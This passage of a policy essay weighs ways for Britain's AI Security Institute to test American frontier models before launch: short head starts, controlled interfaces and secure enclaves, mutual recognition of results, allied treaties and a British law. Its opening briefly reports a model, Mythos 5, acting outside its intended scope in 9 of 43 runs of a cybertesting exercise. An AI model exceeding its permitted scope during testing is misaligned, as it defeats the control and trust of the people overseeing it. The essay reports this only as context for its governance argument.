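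Allied testers can make mistakes too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs in the July test. American officials could reasonably have wanted to see AISI's new safeguards before it tested a more capable model.

But these arguments support giving the US government a head start more than they support excluding other governments for long. Under the June executive order, the US government may have a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. If AISI then took 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, the company would need a version ready about 58 days before launch. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.2 ready for outside testing at least 47 days before launch. If American and British officials had to test one after the other, the company might delay the launch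 or give AISI less time, but if they tested at the same time, they could finish well within 47 days.

A second tester can also find flaws that the first one misses. If two teams work independently and each has a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, compared with 30% for one team. The real gain would be smaller, because teams that share methods tend to miss the same flaws, and the American institute already uses AISI's testing software. Britain adds most when its staff investigate questions that the Americans have not.

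The home government also wants its companies to succeed, and it has less reason to look for harms that would fall mainly on people in other countries. METR's test of Mythos 5.2 suggests that nationality mattered in September. METR, a private American organisation, was examining the model at about the time the White House was asking companies to keep new models from a British government body.

A short head start is therefore reasonable when American officials have found a specific danger and need time to address it. An open-ended wait for every new model is much harder to justify, because it would deprive Britain of early warning about models that pose no particular threat to American systems.

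### Controlled interfaces and secure facilities

A controlled interface lets testers change a model's internal states or train it further without holding the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining this with practices from other industries, such as using accounts that expire automatically and giving each person access only to the information they need. For the most sensitive work, a company can use a document room on its own premises, where it checks and escorts visitors.

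These measures address the fear of leaks and theft, but they may also create a conflict over monitoring. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping records of who connected to a server and what they did, but AISI wants companies to keep no logs of its questions. A company and AISI could agree that the company records each connection while AISI keeps the detailed log, which an independent reviewer could examine after an incident.

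Secure enclaves, a newer tool, could protect both sides further. They are sealed parts of a computer system where a test can run without the tester seeing the model's weights or the company seeing the test questions. However, they require all parties to be online at once, and Charnock and colleagues expect that they will need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

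Better interfaces would probably not have gotten AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because the White House objected to the order in which governments would see the model, not to how they would test it. They would, however, have weakened any claim that AISI was likely to leak the model. They could also help in a dispute like the one in June, since American export law is less likely to cover a tester who never receives the weights. Moving the test to a secure room in San Francisco would add no legal protection, because the deemed export rule also covers sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States.

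### Mutual recognition of test results

Under mutual recognition, governments would agree on common methods and accept each other's results. American and European regulators already rely on many of each other's inspections of medicine factories. For AI, the American institute might test an American model and send its full report to Britain, which would repeat only the tests that concerned it most. This would reduce the burden of being tested by many governments and leave more time before launch.

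The safety institutes have already begun to write common guidance. Butcher reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use his country's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards. Governments would still have to agree on who may test models and how much of a test report they must share.

Mutual recognition could have worked despite the September request, because it lets the home government go first. But it would have given Britain American results instead of access to the models. Those results would be enough only if the Americans tested for the dangers Britain cares about and shared any bad results. Because the American framework is secret, Britain might receive a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Mutual recognition would be more dependable if each government also kept the right to repeat a test when it doubted the result.

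### Treaties between allies

A treaty could secure the home government's consent directly. The United States might promise to let named allied institutes test American models after a fixed head start, and not to ask companies to withhold those models. The two countries' looser April 2024 agreement on joint testing evidently did not prevent the September request.

Belfield's more ambitious ideas include an international agency that would set common standards for national regulation and check that countries follow them. Under a separate agreement, only countries that complied could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier models together, in partnership with companies. Britain would then help develop the models instead of asking to inspect somebody else's.

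Countries have a reason to join because nobody can train a frontier model without chips. But this mainly puts pressure on countries that import chips, and Britain would need to influence the United States, which controls many of the exports. Allies still have some bargaining power. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, and some of the most important are in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of computing power. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take decades.

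A treaty would have held despite the September request if it had bound the United States to a deadline and contained no broad national security exception. Washington would be unlikely to accept those terms for its most dangerous models. A more realistic agreement would let it delay a test for a limited time if it gave Britain a reason in confidence. Under that agreement, Britain might still have received Mythos 5.1 late, but it would have known how long the wait would be.

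### A British law

In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that the government's approach could eventually include legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The government went further in October. The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers for model access among ten gaps in British regulation. It listed the lack of power to stop a dangerous system as a separate gap, since a right to test a model does not by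 itself allow officials to block it.

A law would replace goodwill with a legal duty, which Britain could enforce with fines or restrictions on sales. It might well have preserved access despite the White House's September request, which apparently had no legal force in the United States. Anthropic could have replied that it was selling Fable 5.1 in Britain and had to show officials there the underlying model, which would have given a cautious company a reason to refuse. But the White House could then have turned its request into an export order, and the British law would probably not have secured access against that. A company could also leave Britain out of a launch, which would cost it less than leaving out the EU, a much larger market.

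The law would have to specify what officials may test. eWeek points out that testing a model alone differs from testing an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. The July incident involved agents with internet access, so officials who could only question a chatbot would miss some of the behaviour that most worried AISI. The law would also need to cover unreleased models, or officials could demand access only after launch.

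Legal powers might also make companies less open with AISI. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its work with OpenAI in 2025 depended on weekly meetings and early versions of safeguards. Engineers may share less with someone who can fine their employer. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving another body the power to demand a model and letting AISI continue its voluntary work. Ministers would then use the legal power only when a company refused.
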